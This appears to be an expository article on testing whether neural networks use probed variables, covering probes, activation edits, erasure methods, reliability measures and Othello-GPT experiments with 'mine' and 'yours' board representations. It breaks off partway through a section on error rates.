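# Editing a network along a newly chosen linear variable to test whether the network uses it

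## What a probe shows and what an edit tests

A trained neural network computes its output in stages, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. To probe the network, a researcher trains a small separate classifier to predict some fact about the input from those activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense or whether a square on a game board holds a black disc. This shows whether the activations contain information about that fact. To test whether the output depends on that information, the researcher edits the activations partway through a run and lets the rest of the computation continue from the changed values.

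Sometimes a simple probe fails to find a variable, but the same kind of probe succeeds after researchers define the variable differently. This has happened with both board-game models and language models. The probe's success doesn't show whether the network uses the newly defined variable in its computation, so researchers usually test that by editing the network along the direction the new probe found.

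### The residual stream, directions and probes

Most of this work concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer turns each token of its input (a word, a piece of a word, a move in a game) into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the vector at each token position as a communication channel, the residual stream. Every layer reads from it by a linear projection and adds its own result back. A layer has two parts: attention heads, which move information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. If x is the vector entering a layer, then

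x_mid = x + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

and after the last layer a final matrix turns the vector into a score for every possible next token.

Because layers only add to the stream, information stays there unless a later layer deletes it, so an edit at one layer can reach all the layers above. The stream also has no preferred axes, since rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the network's behavior unchanged. So there is no reason to expect any single number in the vector x to stand for "black". Researchers instead look for a direction, given by a unit vector d, and take the coordinate of x along it, d·x.

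A linear probe finds such directions. The probe that Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) use in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* computes softmax(Wx). It takes one weighted sum of the activations for each class, and softmax converts these sums into probabilities. The weights for a class are a direction in the residual stream. A nonlinear probe computes softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x)), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and this hidden layer lets it combine several directions. The extra power makes its results harder to interpret. According to *Pareto Probing* (2020), the usual view in the field is that probes should be simple, since a complex probe may have learned the task itself, and its accuracy then reflects the probe more than the network.

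### Why the definition of the variable matters

For one disc on a board, let c be its colour and s the side to move, each +1 for black and −1 for white. Suppose the network stores the product m = c × s along a direction d, so that x = m d.

| Colour c | Side to move s | Stored value m = c × s | Whose disc |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (black) | +1 (black) | +1 | player to move |
| +1 (black) | −1 (white) | −1 | opponent |
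| −1 (white) | +1 (black) | −1 | opponent |
| −1 (white) | −1 (white) | +1 | player to move |

If the four cases are equally common, the disc is black half the time and white half the time, whether the activation has m = +1 or m = −1. A probe for c is therefore right 50% of the time, which is chance. A probe for m uses the sign of d·x and is always right.

A real network will often store the side to move as well, along a second direction e, so that x = m d + s e. Colour is now recoverable, because c = m × s. A linear probe still cannot recover it. The four cases are the corners of a square, with black on one diagonal and white on the other, and no straight line separates them. Logistic regression settles on zero weights and gives every case a probability of one half; even the luckiest line gets only three of the four right. A nonlinear probe, on the other hand, needs just two hidden units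 and a constant:

c = ReLU(m + s) + ReLU(−m − s) − 1

The network holds two simple facts linearly and the probe multiplies them, but a researcher who tested only c would conclude that the network encodes colour nonlinearly. Something similar happened with Othello-GPT, a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for black and white did poorly until Nanda and colleagues relabelled the discs as "mine" and "yours".

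The definition of m also determines the direction of an edit. Turning a black disc white means reversing m, which takes a push of −2d when black is to move and +2d when white is. There is no fixed "white" direction, and adding one would push the wrong way on half the moves. The push from "mine" to "yours" is always −2d. Because the side to move is unchanged, reversing m reverses the disc's colour. The edited activations should then represent the same board with one disc flipped, a counterfactual state whose legal moves are determined by the rules of the game.

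### Four claims

A probe can read m without error and still not show whether the network uses m. It helps to separate four claims, each stronger than the last, and ask which experiment provides evidence about each.

1. The variable is decodable. The experiment is a probe, scored on inputs outside its training set.
2. Setting the variable changes the output as the variable implies. The experiment is an edit towards a definite counterfactual state, with the output compared against the correct output for that state.
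3. Ordinary runs use the variable, through the place where the probe found it. Here researchers remove the variable, or replace its value with one from another ordinary run, and see whether the output suffers or follows.
4. That place is the variable's only route to the output. Someone has to remove every trace of the variable there and check whether the output still tracks it.

An edit along a direction can change the output even if the network does not use that direction in normal runs. Suppose later layers respond to a direction f, but the coordinate along f never varies on ordinary inputs. Then f normally carries no information, but an edit along it still changes the output. Such a direction is called a dormant pathway. A probe direction that mixes a little of f with a component that later layers ignore could decode well because of the ignored component and steer well because of f, even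 though the network does not use it.

The third can also hold without the fourth. Suppose the network stores two copies of m along perpendicular directions and scores a move by their sum, 2m. Removing one copy reduces the score to m, which leaves its sign and the chosen move unchanged. A researcher who counted only changed moves would find none and might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the variable, even though the change in the score shows that it does.

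Two recent papers make similar distinctions. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) treats erasure as a test of whether a variable is necessary, and movement along a direction as a test of whether it has predictable effects. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) adds that neither test bounds the number of dimensions a mechanism occupies, and leaves that question to distributed alignment search, which trains directions for their effect on the output. It also takes successful steering as proof that the probe's direction participates in producing the output. That seems too strong, at least for ordinary runs, because steering would also succeed if it activated a pathway that is normally dormant.

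### The basic edits

Four edits account for most of the experiments. Each changes the coordinate along d and leaves everything perpendicular to d alone.

| Edit | Formula | Coordinate along d afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Add a multiple of the direction | x′ = x + αd | d·x + α |
| Negate the coordinate | x′ = x − 2(d·x)d | −d·x |
| Project it out | x′ = x − (d·x)d | 0 |
| Copy it from another run | x′ = x + (d·x_source − d·x)d | d·x_source |

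Addition requires choosing a strength. In the board example, α = −2 turns +1 into −1, as intended, but it also turns −1 into −3, a value that no board produces. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which edits the direction for the language a model writes in, sets the scale by the average distance between source and target language, then sweeps a multiplier from 0 to 30. It also adds random vectors of the same length to check whether the effect comes from the direction rather than the size of the edit.

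Negating the coordinate moves an activation to the other class only if the two classes lie symmetrically around zero. If they lie symmetrically around some mean μ instead, the formula becomes x′ = x − 2((x − μ)·d)d. Projection needs the same correction, which sets the coordinate to its average. For the disc, that average is 0, which means neither "mine" nor "yours", and no board has such a disc. Copying avoids this problem because the new coordinate comes from a real run, but it can still combine that coordinate with other activations that never occur with it.

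All four formulas presuppose the right d, and the probe that decodes best may not supply it. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show why for probes that predict a number by least squares. Break the activations down into their principal directions, which are uncorrelated with one another. The probe's weight on each is then

w = covariance with the target ÷ (variance along the direction + λ/n)

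where n is the number of samples and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. With no penalty (λ = 0), a direction along which the activations barely vary can receive an enormous weight from a tiny covariance with the target. Such directions can improve the decoding even if nothing downstream reads them.

Their test on the language model Llama-2-7B used the birth years of 8,000 named people. They copied one person's coordinate into the run for another and measured how far the predicted decade moved towards the first person's. The squared error was 13.7 with the unpenalised probe, the same as with no edit. It fell to 7.1 with a penalised probe and to 6.4 with distributed alignment search. Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty by how well the edits worked and held no data back for testing, so 7.1 probably understates the error a little. Since the other two directions do move the prediction,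 a researcher with only the unpenalised probe would have wrongly attributed the failure to the network rather than the probe.

### Decodable but not used

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether probes find information that networks do not need. They trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained one set of encoders only on the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense was constant in these pairs, so it could not help with the task. For comparison, they trained the same encoders on an equal number of pairs with mixed tenses. Then they froze all the encoders and trained a probe to tell past from present tense.

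Probe accuracy was nearly the same in both cases. For the simplest encoder, which adds up word vectors, it was 82.2% when the task did not require tense and 82.4% with mixed tenses, against a chance level of 50%. Experiments on the number of the subject and of the object gave similar results. This was largely because the encoders started with word vectors from earlier training on other text. With random starting vectors, the tense probe's accuracy for another encoder fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, still above chance. A network can thus encode a property that its training never rewarded. However, the design includes no edit, so it cannot show that the outputs do not depend on tense when tense varies.

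Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues took that step a month later in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They removed a property from a network's activations and measured how this affected the network's main task. The network was BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context, and the properties were six kinds of grammatical and name labels. To remove a property, they used iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They trained a linear classifier to predict the property, then removed the directions the classifier used from the activations. They repeated this with new classifiers until one did no better than guessing the most common label. They then passed the resulting vector to BERT's word-prediction layer.

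Each erasure had two controls. One removed the same number of random directions, to measure how much damage any removal would do. The other gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its last step, to test whether the lost property alone explained the damage.

When BERT could see the whole sentence, it predicted words with 94% accuracy. Erasing coarse part-of-speech labels cut this to 61.9%, compared with 89.7% for random removal. A probe correctly identified whether a word began a phrase 85.1% of the time, compared with 59.3% for guessing, but erasing that information left word prediction at 94.2%, slightly higher than before. Word prediction therefore did not need the information in the final layer, even though a probe could decode it there. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in an earlier layer, so any claim about use has to specify where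 in the network it applies. When the target word was hidden, erasing phrase-boundary information lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

They also report no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance for word prediction (p = 0.87). With only six properties, this is weak evidence either way, so the argument rests mainly on the phrase-boundary result.

The erasures that did hurt are harder to interpret. To erase grammatical dependencies, INLP removed 738 of 768 directions, and accuracy fell to 7.1%, but random removal alone lowered it to 12.3%. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the six experiments and found that random removal did more harm than INLP in two of them. They then tried two methods that remove less. One, mean projection, removes a single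 direction per class, from the mean of that class to the mean of all the others. Erasing dependencies this way took 41 directions and left accuracy at 79.5%, compared with 94.0% after removing 41 random directions. Word prediction therefore does use the information, but far less of it than the original drop suggested. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues lacked the data to repeat the phrase-boundary test. Its finding of no harm is less open to the same objection, because removing too much should have caused harm if word prediction used the information, although INLP guarantees only that no linear trace remains.

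In newer models, too, a probe can be accurate when an edit has no selective effect. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that probes were at least 99.9% accurate in every layer of BAGEL, a model that handles text and images, but that edits along one or several directions had no spatially selective effect. Probes were equally accurate in Chameleon-7B, where an edit along one direction did work.

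A model can also use only part of a probe's direction. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of many separate features, to break down a probe for true and false statements in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Of the 100 features closest to the probe's direction, only 12 were among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing features on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. Over five repetitions the difference was smaller, at 10.5% for features on both lists and 5.9% for those that mattered only to the probe, with random features still at 1%. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) accordingly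 recommends using probes to suggest hypotheses and then testing them with edits.

### Completeness and selectivity

If an edit has no effect on the output, the network may ignore the variable, or the edit may not have properly changed it. An edit with a large effect may also have changed something else. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) defines a measure for each problem. Completeness is how fully the edit changed the target variable, and selectivity is how little it changed other variables.

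To measure them they train validation probes, separate from the probes that guide the edit and on separate data, and apply these to the edited activations. The distance between two probability distributions is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences. For an edit meant to set a variable to a new value,

completeness = 1 − distance(probe's output after the edit, certainty in the new value)

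For an edit meant to erase a variable with k possible values, the goal is an even spread over all of them:

completeness = 1 − k/(k − 1) × distance(probe's output after the edit, even spread)

If an edit should make a subject plural and the validation probe then gives plural a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. If the edit should have erased number altogether, the same reading gives 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. Selectivity compares a probe for some other variable before and after the edit:

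selectivity = 1 − distance(after, before) ÷ (largest distance possible)

The harmonic mean of the two is the edit's reliability. An edit that does nothing is perfectly selective and wholly incomplete, so it scores zero. (An older usage, from Hewitt and Liang in 2019, calls the gap between a probe's accuracy on a real task and on a control task "selectivity"; the two measures have nothing to do with each other.)

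Canby and colleagues tried this on BERT, using sentences with the verb missing after a phrase such as "the boy with the keys". The verb should agree in number with the subject ("boy"), not with the noun just before the gap ("keys"). *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) applied the measures to sentences from the same collection in two decoder models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the much smaller Pythia-70M. The scores below are for the final layer.

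| Model | Edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | AlterRep (moves the vector across the linear probes' boundaries) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| BERT | FGSM (follows a nonlinear probe's gradient) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| BERT | INLP (erases) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3-8B | AlterRep | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3-8B | FGSM | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3-8B | HDMI (follows the gradient of the model's own output) | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
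| Pythia-70M | AlterRep | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Pythia-70M | HDMI | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The ranking of the methods depends on both the layer and the model. In BERT, edits guided by nonlinear probes were more reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep's edits were more reliable only in layers 10 to 12. On Pythia, AlterRep's selectivity fell, which shows that the ranking also varies by model.

AlterRep and INLP use the same classifiers, but AlterRep scores 1.00 for completeness and INLP scores 0.33. Canby and colleagues suspect that INLP scores lower because it is an erasure method. A sentence can have a singular or a plural subject but not one without number, so a validation probe is never trained on anything like an erased vector and may respond to one arbitrarily. A low score could then reflect arbitrary responses as much as surviving information. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and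 Steering* (2026) avoids this problem by training a new probe on the erased vectors. In its controlled experiment, a new nonlinear probe stayed near chance after the erasure, so thorough removal seems possible in at least some settings.

HDMI has the best reliability on both decoder models, but it is unsuited to testing whether a network uses a variable. It selects each edit to raise the score of one verb form and lower that of the other, so the resulting change in output doesn't show what role grammatical number plays in an ordinary run.

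Testing selectivity also requires deciding which other variables should not change. In the board example, an edit that reverses m must also reverse the colour c, because the side to move has not changed. A validation probe for colour would therefore register a large shift. Treating that shift as an unwanted side effect would count against a successful edit, so selectivity should be checked on s instead.

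## Othello-GPT: editing the board through a nonlinear probe

Board games suit these experiments because the rules determine the correct output for any board state. After an edit, researchers can use a short program to list the legal moves on the counterfactual board and compare the network's predictions with that list. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT for such a test in *Emergent World Representations*.

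### The game and the model

Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each disc is black on one side and white on the other. The game starts with two discs of each colour in the centre, and black moves first. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs along a row, column or diagonal between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The player then turns the trapped discs over. A player with no legal move passes.

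At the start of the game, white has D4 and E5 and black has D5 and E4 (letters for columns, numbers for rows). Black can play C4, D3, E6 or F5. For example, D3 traps the white disc on D4 against the black one on D5. If the disc on D4 is changed to black and it is still black's turn, C4 and D3 become illegal because they no longer trap anything. E6 and F5 stay legal because they still trap the white disc on E5, and F6 becomes legal because it now traps that disc along the diagonal from D4.

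Working out the board from a list of moves takes some computation. The list shows directly which squares are occupied, but a disc can change colour many times, and a move can flip discs several squares away.

Othello-GPT is a transformer with 8 layers, 8 attention heads per layer and a residual stream of 512 dimensions. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre. It receives a game as a sequence of squares and predicts the next square. The input includes neither the board nor the rules, and each square's vector starts out random, so the network has to learn even which squares are neighbours.

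Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. On games outside the training set, its most probable move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising games cannot explain this, because a copy trained without any games that opened with C4, one of the four possible openings, still had an error rate of 0.02%. Another copy, trained on about 140,000 championship games, less a fifth held back for validation, made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time. Unless stated otherwise, the results below are for the network trained on random games.

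### Probes for black, white and empty

For each square, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify it as black, white or empty from the activations at the latest move. At every layer, they trained both linear probes and probes with one hidden layer, and they did the same on an untrained network for comparison. The table gives the percentage of squares the probes got wrong.

| Layer | Linear probe, untrained network | Linear probe, trained network | Two-layer probe, untrained network | Two-layer probe, trained network |
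|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 4.6 |

The linear probes' 20% error on the trained network is only a little better than a probe could achieve by guessing colour, which means they hardly detect colour at all. Guessing "empty" every time gives an error of 52.95%, so about 53% of squares are occupied on average. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random would therefore be wrong about 26% of the time. The linear probes on the untrained network do about that well.

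The two-layer probes have an error rate of 1.7% at layer 7, but they get about a quarter of the squares wrong on the untrained network. The untrained network preserves some information about the moves, so the probes should have done well there too if they were computing the board from the moves on their own. They don't seem to be doing that. Across 100 random seeds, the standard deviation of the error rates was less than 0.1 percentage points.

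### The edit, step by step

These probes could decode the board from the network's activations. To test whether the predictions depended on this information, Li and colleagues edited the activations until a probe gave a different colour for one square, then let the network finish its computation.

1. Choose a partial game, a square and a new state for that square. Run the network up to a chosen starting layer.
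2. Take the activation vector x at the latest move and apply that layer's probe for the square. Measure the loss, L = −log(probability of the new state).
3. Move x a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, x ← x − α ∂L/∂x, where α is the step size. Repeat this several times, until the probe gives the new state. The weights of the probe and of the network stay fixed.
4. Compute the next layer from the edited vector, then edit its output in the same way with that layer's probe.
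5. Continue to the last layer and read off the predicted moves.

This edit applies gradient descent, the method that trains networks, to an activation instead of the weights. Unlike the four basic edits, it has no fixed direction, because the gradient of a nonlinear probe depends on the current value of x.

All 64 squares share the same 512 numbers, so an edit meant for one square could also change others. Li and colleagues tried penalizing changes to the probes' outputs for the other squares, but this made no clear difference. Across nine penalty strengths, the average number of wrong moves ranged from 0.19 to 0.77, compared with 0.22 without the penalty. The network's predictions are a partial check on selectivity, because an edit that also flipped other discs would often produce the wrong set of legal moves.

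### Scoring the predictions against the rules

The benchmark has 1,000 cases in which legal play can reach the edited board and 1,000 in which it cannot. For an edited board with N legal moves, the test takes the network's N most probable moves and counts the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them.

In the opening example, the legal moves on the edited board are E6, F5 and F6. If the edit had no effect, the network's four top-ranked moves would still be C4, D3, E6 and F5. Its top three would then include at least one of C4 and D3 and leave out F6, which makes two or four errors. The null baseline is the average error count with unedited activations.

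| Edited boards | Errors without the edit (null baseline) | Errors after the edit | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable by legal play | 2.68 | 0.12 | 96% |
| Unreachable | 2.59 | 0.06 | 98% |

Each illegal move in the top N displaces a legal one, so errors come in pairs. An average of 0.12 errors per case is about 60 pairs in 1,000 cases, and roughly 940 or more of those cases have every move correct.

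The null baseline is low because most moves stay legal when one disc changes. Li and colleagues report that the set of legal moves changes by 2.12 squares on average. For the same reason, they did not score only the most probable move, which would often have been legal on the edited board even if the edit had done nothing.

The result doesn't depend on taking exactly N moves. Another version of the paper counts a move as predicted if its probability exceeds 1/(2N), half the probability it would have if all legal moves were equally likely. By this measure, the errors were 0.22 and 0.18, against null baselines of 2.23 and 1.76, so the edit still removed about 90% of them. That version also reports that every edit guided by the linear black/white/empty probes left more errors than making no edit.

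Li and colleagues also used the edit to map which discs a prediction depended on. They flipped each disc in turn and recorded how much the probability of the network's top move fell. The discs with large effects were nearly always the ones that made the move legal: the trapped discs and the player's own disc at the far end of the line. When a move trapped discs along two lines, flipping a disc in one line did not lead the network to rule out the move, which was correct because the other line still made it legal. They show this only for selected positions and give no overall score, but it suggests that the edited board affects the predictions through the rules of the game. In the copy trained on championship games, many other discs also mattered, as one would expect if it had learned from players who were trying to win.

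### Why unreachable boards are the harder test

Suppose the network stored only a summary of the moves so far and didn't represent individual squares. A flexible probe might still compute the board from that summary. Editing the activations until the probe gave a different board might then change the summary to that of another legal game that leads to the new board. The network would predict the right moves for that game, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that it represented individual squares.

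This explanation fails for a board that no legal game can produce, because the edited activations have no other game to match. The example with D4 turned black is such a board, since the only legal position with four discs is the starting one. *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, Kenneth Li's account of the work for general readers in The Gradient, mentions boards with two disconnected blocks of discs, which cannot arise in play because every new disc has to touch one already on the board. The errors were just as low on unreachable boards, so the network must be able to combine the states of squares in ways that never occurred in its training games.

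The network need not represent the board as a single whole, though. Whether a move is legal depends only on the lines through its square, and a board that is impossible as a whole can consist of lines that all occur in ordinary games. The test is therefore strong evidence that the network doesn't rely on a summary of whole games, but weaker evidence that it doesn't rely on separate facts about lines.

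### The next layer restored the disc

Li and colleagues expected that editing one layer would not be enough, and they show a case where it wasn't. After they changed the colour of the disc on C4 at layer 5, the probe gave the new colour at that layer, but it gave the original colour again at layer 6, before any further edit. The disc kept its new colour once they had repeated the edit at later layers.

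One possible reason is that the information is also stored elsewhere. The edit changes the activations only at the latest move, so attention heads in later layers can still retrieve information about the original board from the positions of earlier moves. Nanda and colleagues later found that their own simpler edits also had to cover enough layers. They suggest two other possible reasons. The network may still use information that earlier layers wrote to the residual stream, or later layers may compensate for the edit, which is called self-repair.

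The first edit may instead have been incomplete. Gradient descent stops when the layer 5 probe gives the new colour, and it may do this by changing something that layer 6 does not read. In that case, the representation that layer 6 reads never changed, so layer 6 did not restore the disc. A single displayed case cannot distinguish these explanations.

The depth of the edit also matters. According to Li and colleagues, edits that start too early disturb layers that do not yet reliably represent the board. Edits confined to the last layers change the probes' outputs but leave too little computation to change the predictions to match.

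Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found a similar pattern in their eight-layer Othello model. They used linear probes to read whose disc is on each square, and edited one layer at a time. They took two possible next moves from the same position and edited the model's run on the first so that its board matched the board after the second. If the edit worked, the model's predictions should match too. Averaged over 50 games, the edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no effect in the last two layers, although the probes there were 99.5% accurate.

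One edit at the right depth can therefore have a substantial effect, and Li and colleagues may have needed several partly because of their method. However, Li and colleagues counted legal moves, while Hazineh and colleagues measured how similar two sets of move scores were, which would also detect a partial effect. The two studies' results are more clearly consistent for the last layers, where the board is still decodable but the network has mostly finished using it.

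### Which variable did the edit change?

Nanda and colleagues found that the network linearly encodes whether the disc on each square belongs to the player to move or the opponent. Li and colleagues had earlier described the variable as the absolute colour of each disc and concluded that its encoding was nonlinear "in an essential way". Their edit used that description and produced low error rates, which seemed to support their account.

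Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, an earlier essay, suggests how the two results fit together. He guesses that the two-layer probe extracted two linear features, "I am playing white" and "this square has my colour", and combined them to get the absolute colour. The single-disc example shows what gradient descent does to such a probe. With m for whose disc it is and s for the side to move, the probe's formula for the colour shortens to

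c = |m + s| − 1

Suppose a researcher wants to turn a black disc white, which means changing c from +1 to −1. If black is to move, m and s are both +1, and gradient descent lowers them together until they reach 0. If white is to move, both are −1, and gradient descent raises them to 0. It moves m in the correct direction in both cases, even though the researcher specified only the absolute colour. A linear black/white probe has a fixed direction, so editing along it moves m the wrong way on half the moves, which would explain why edits guided by the linear probes failed.

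While black is to move, "turn this black disc white" and "give this disc of mine to the opponent" specify the same counterfactual board, with the same legal moves. A successful edit should therefore produce low errors under either description, so the benchmark could not distinguish between them. The experiment showed that the network's predictions depend on the board, but not which variable represents the board inside the network.

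Nanda reports that Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, predicted that the probe was doing computation on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, thought the representation was truly nonlinear. Nanda expected a linear representation but took the successful edits as moderate evidence against that view.

He was also wary of the method. Gradient descent is powerful enough to push activations far from anything that occurs in normal operation, and the network's response there may reveal little about how it usually works. The single-disc example has this problem in a small way: the edit ends at m = 0 and s = 0, which means that the disc belongs to neither player and it is nobody's turn. (A real probe has many more hidden units, so its edits need not end at such a point.)

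Nanda still considered the result very strong evidence that the predictions depend on what the probe had found, because the network computed the legal moves for the edited board, which is not trivial. Gradient descent could not have supplied those moves, since its target was the state of one square and it never used the network's predictions, so the later layers must have computed them from the edited activations. A dormant pathway is also an unlikely explanation, because it would have to apply the rules of Othello correctly without any training pressure to do so.

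Later work also concluded that the network uses its representation of the board, but described that representation as linear rather than nonlinear. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as first updating a linear representation of the board and then using it to predict legal moves.

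## Othello-GPT: flipping squares along the mine and yours directions

Li and colleagues' edit produced the right legal moves but could not show whether the network stores each disc's colour or whether the disc belongs to the player about to move. Nanda noticed a neuron that responded to a pattern of white and black discs on one player's turns, and to the same pattern with the colours swapped on the other player's turns. He therefore trained one linear probe for black, white and empty only on positions with black to move, and another only on positions with white to move. Both probes were nearly perfect.

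For each square, such a probe has one direction for black and one for white, and the difference between them separates the two colours. Nanda found that this difference in the black-to-move probe was nearly the negative of that in the white-to-move probe. Each probe also worked fairly well on the other player's turns once he swapped its black and white answers.

This reversal follows from the formula m = c × s in the single-disc example. When black is to move, s = +1 and m equals c, so a colour probe finds the direction d. When white is to move, s = −1 and m equals −c, so the probe finds −d. A single probe for all positions has to fit both d and −d, which cancel.

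### New labels for the same discs

Nanda and colleagues then changed the labels and trained a single linear probe on all positions. On odd-numbered moves, when black plays, they labelled black discs "mine" and white discs "yours", and they did the reverse on even-numbered moves. They tested the probes on 1,000 games outside the training set, at eight points in the network.

The linear probes for black, white and empty never exceeded 75.0% accuracy, about the level of guessing each disc's colour. Nonlinear probes for the same labels reached 98.7%. Changing the labels to mine, yours and empty raised the linear probes' accuracy to 99.6%, slightly above that of the nonlinear probes.

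Hazineh and colleagues found the same pattern in an eight-layer network they trained themselves. The table gives the percentage of squares that their linear probes classified correctly.

| Layer | Black, white, empty | Mine, yours, empty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7 | 90.8 |
| 2 | 75.8 | 94.8 |
| 3 | 75.7 | 97.1 |
| 4 | 75.7 | 98.3 |
| 5 | 75.6 | 99.1 |
| 6 | 75.4 | 99.5 |
| 7 | 74.9 | 99.5 |
| 8 | 74.9 | 99.5 |

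Accuracy rises with depth for the mine and yours labels but stays flat for black and white. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin trained another network on 5 million games and got more than 97% accuracy with the mine and yours labels in layers 5 to 8. Baldwin based the labels on whose turn it actually was, because a pass breaks the alternation between the two sides.

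### How much the placement of discs already predicts

A score of 75% could suggest that the linear probe for black and white detects colour to some extent. Garg (2026) tested this in *How High Is 0.6?* by measuring how much of the board a classifier can predict from the moves without working out any flips. For each square, the classifier received facts such as whether anyone had played there, which player, and how many moves ago. Together these facts describe the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour.

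Garg calls the accuracy of the best such classifier the floor. The ceiling is 100%, because the moves fully determine the board. A probe's score then becomes the share of the gap between floor and ceiling that it closes:

share = (probe accuracy − floor) ÷ (1 − floor)

| Target | Floor | Linear probe | Share of the gap | Nonlinear probe | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | 80% | 74% | −30% | 89% | 45% |
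| Mine, theirs, empty | 81% | 99% | 92% | 98% | 92% |

The linear probe for absolute colour did worse than placement alone, so its accuracy is not evidence that the activations contain the effect of any flip. The linear probe for relative colour closed nearly all of the gap, which placement can't explain. Garg used the network that Li and colleagues released, with 1,000 new games. The probes had fewer training positions per square than in the original work, so their scores are probably a little low.

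The floor for black and white depends on the kind of classifier. The placement facts record who played on a square relative to the player now to move, so a linear classifier has the same difficulty recovering absolute colour from them as from the activations. It reached only 76%. The 80% came from gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees and can take account of which side is moving. The linear probe falls short of both figures. Garg points out that a classifier that also estimated flips by some rule of thumb would raise the floor. The relative probe would then close a smaller share of the gap.

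Garg's method is a way of weighing probe scores and does not test whether the network uses the variable. That takes an edit.

### Two linear edits

Nanda's first edit changed the residual stream at a single layer. He took the difference between the black and white directions in his black-to-move probe and scaled it to length one, which gave a unit vector d for each square. Then he replaced the coordinate along d with −k times its value:

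x′ = x − (1 + k)(d·x)d

With k = 1, the edit negates the coordinate. Nanda tried values of k from 0 to 16. He usually made the edit after layer 4, the fifth of the eight layers (counting from zero).

The size of this push depends on the disc's existing coordinate. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the coordinate is usually near +3 for a disc belonging to the player to move and near −3 for an opponent's disc. The researcher wants to flip three of the player's discs to the opponent. The first has the usual coordinate, the second has a weak coordinate of 0.2, and the probe slightly misreads the third as −0.2.

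| Coordinate before the edit | Multiply by −1 | Multiply by −16 | Add −6 | Set to −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −3 | −48 | −3 | −3 |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | −3.2 | −5.8 | −3 |
| −0.2 | 0.2 | 3.2 | −6.2 | −3 |

Multiplying by −1 works for the usual disc but barely changes the weak one. Multiplying by −16 works for the weak disc but moves the usual one to −48, far beyond any ordinary value. No choice of k works for the misread disc, because a larger k only pushes it further towards "mine". The edit does nothing when the coordinate is zero. Nanda suspected that the coordinate's original size was irrelevant and suggested replacing the coordinate with a constant, as in the last column.

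Nanda and colleagues instead added a fixed multiple of a probe direction:

x′ = x + αp

Here p is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on the chosen square, and α sets the strength. The edit adds the "mine" direction to turn an opponent's disc into one belonging to the player to move, and the "empty" direction to erase a disc. It needs no gradient descent, and it shifts the activation by the same amount whatever its coordinate along p was before.

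They made this addition at every layer. Each layer adds to the residual stream without replacing it, so the additions accumulate. Nanda and colleagues found that the probes for different layers point in similar directions, so eight additions of size α would move the final coordinate by close to 8α if the layers in between did nothing to counteract them. Editing every layer is therefore a much stronger intervention than a single addition with the same α.

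### Errors removed

Nanda and colleagues scored the edits on a benchmark of 1,000 cases by counting wrong moves, the same measure Li and colleagues used. They also tested erasing, which Li and colleagues had not tried.

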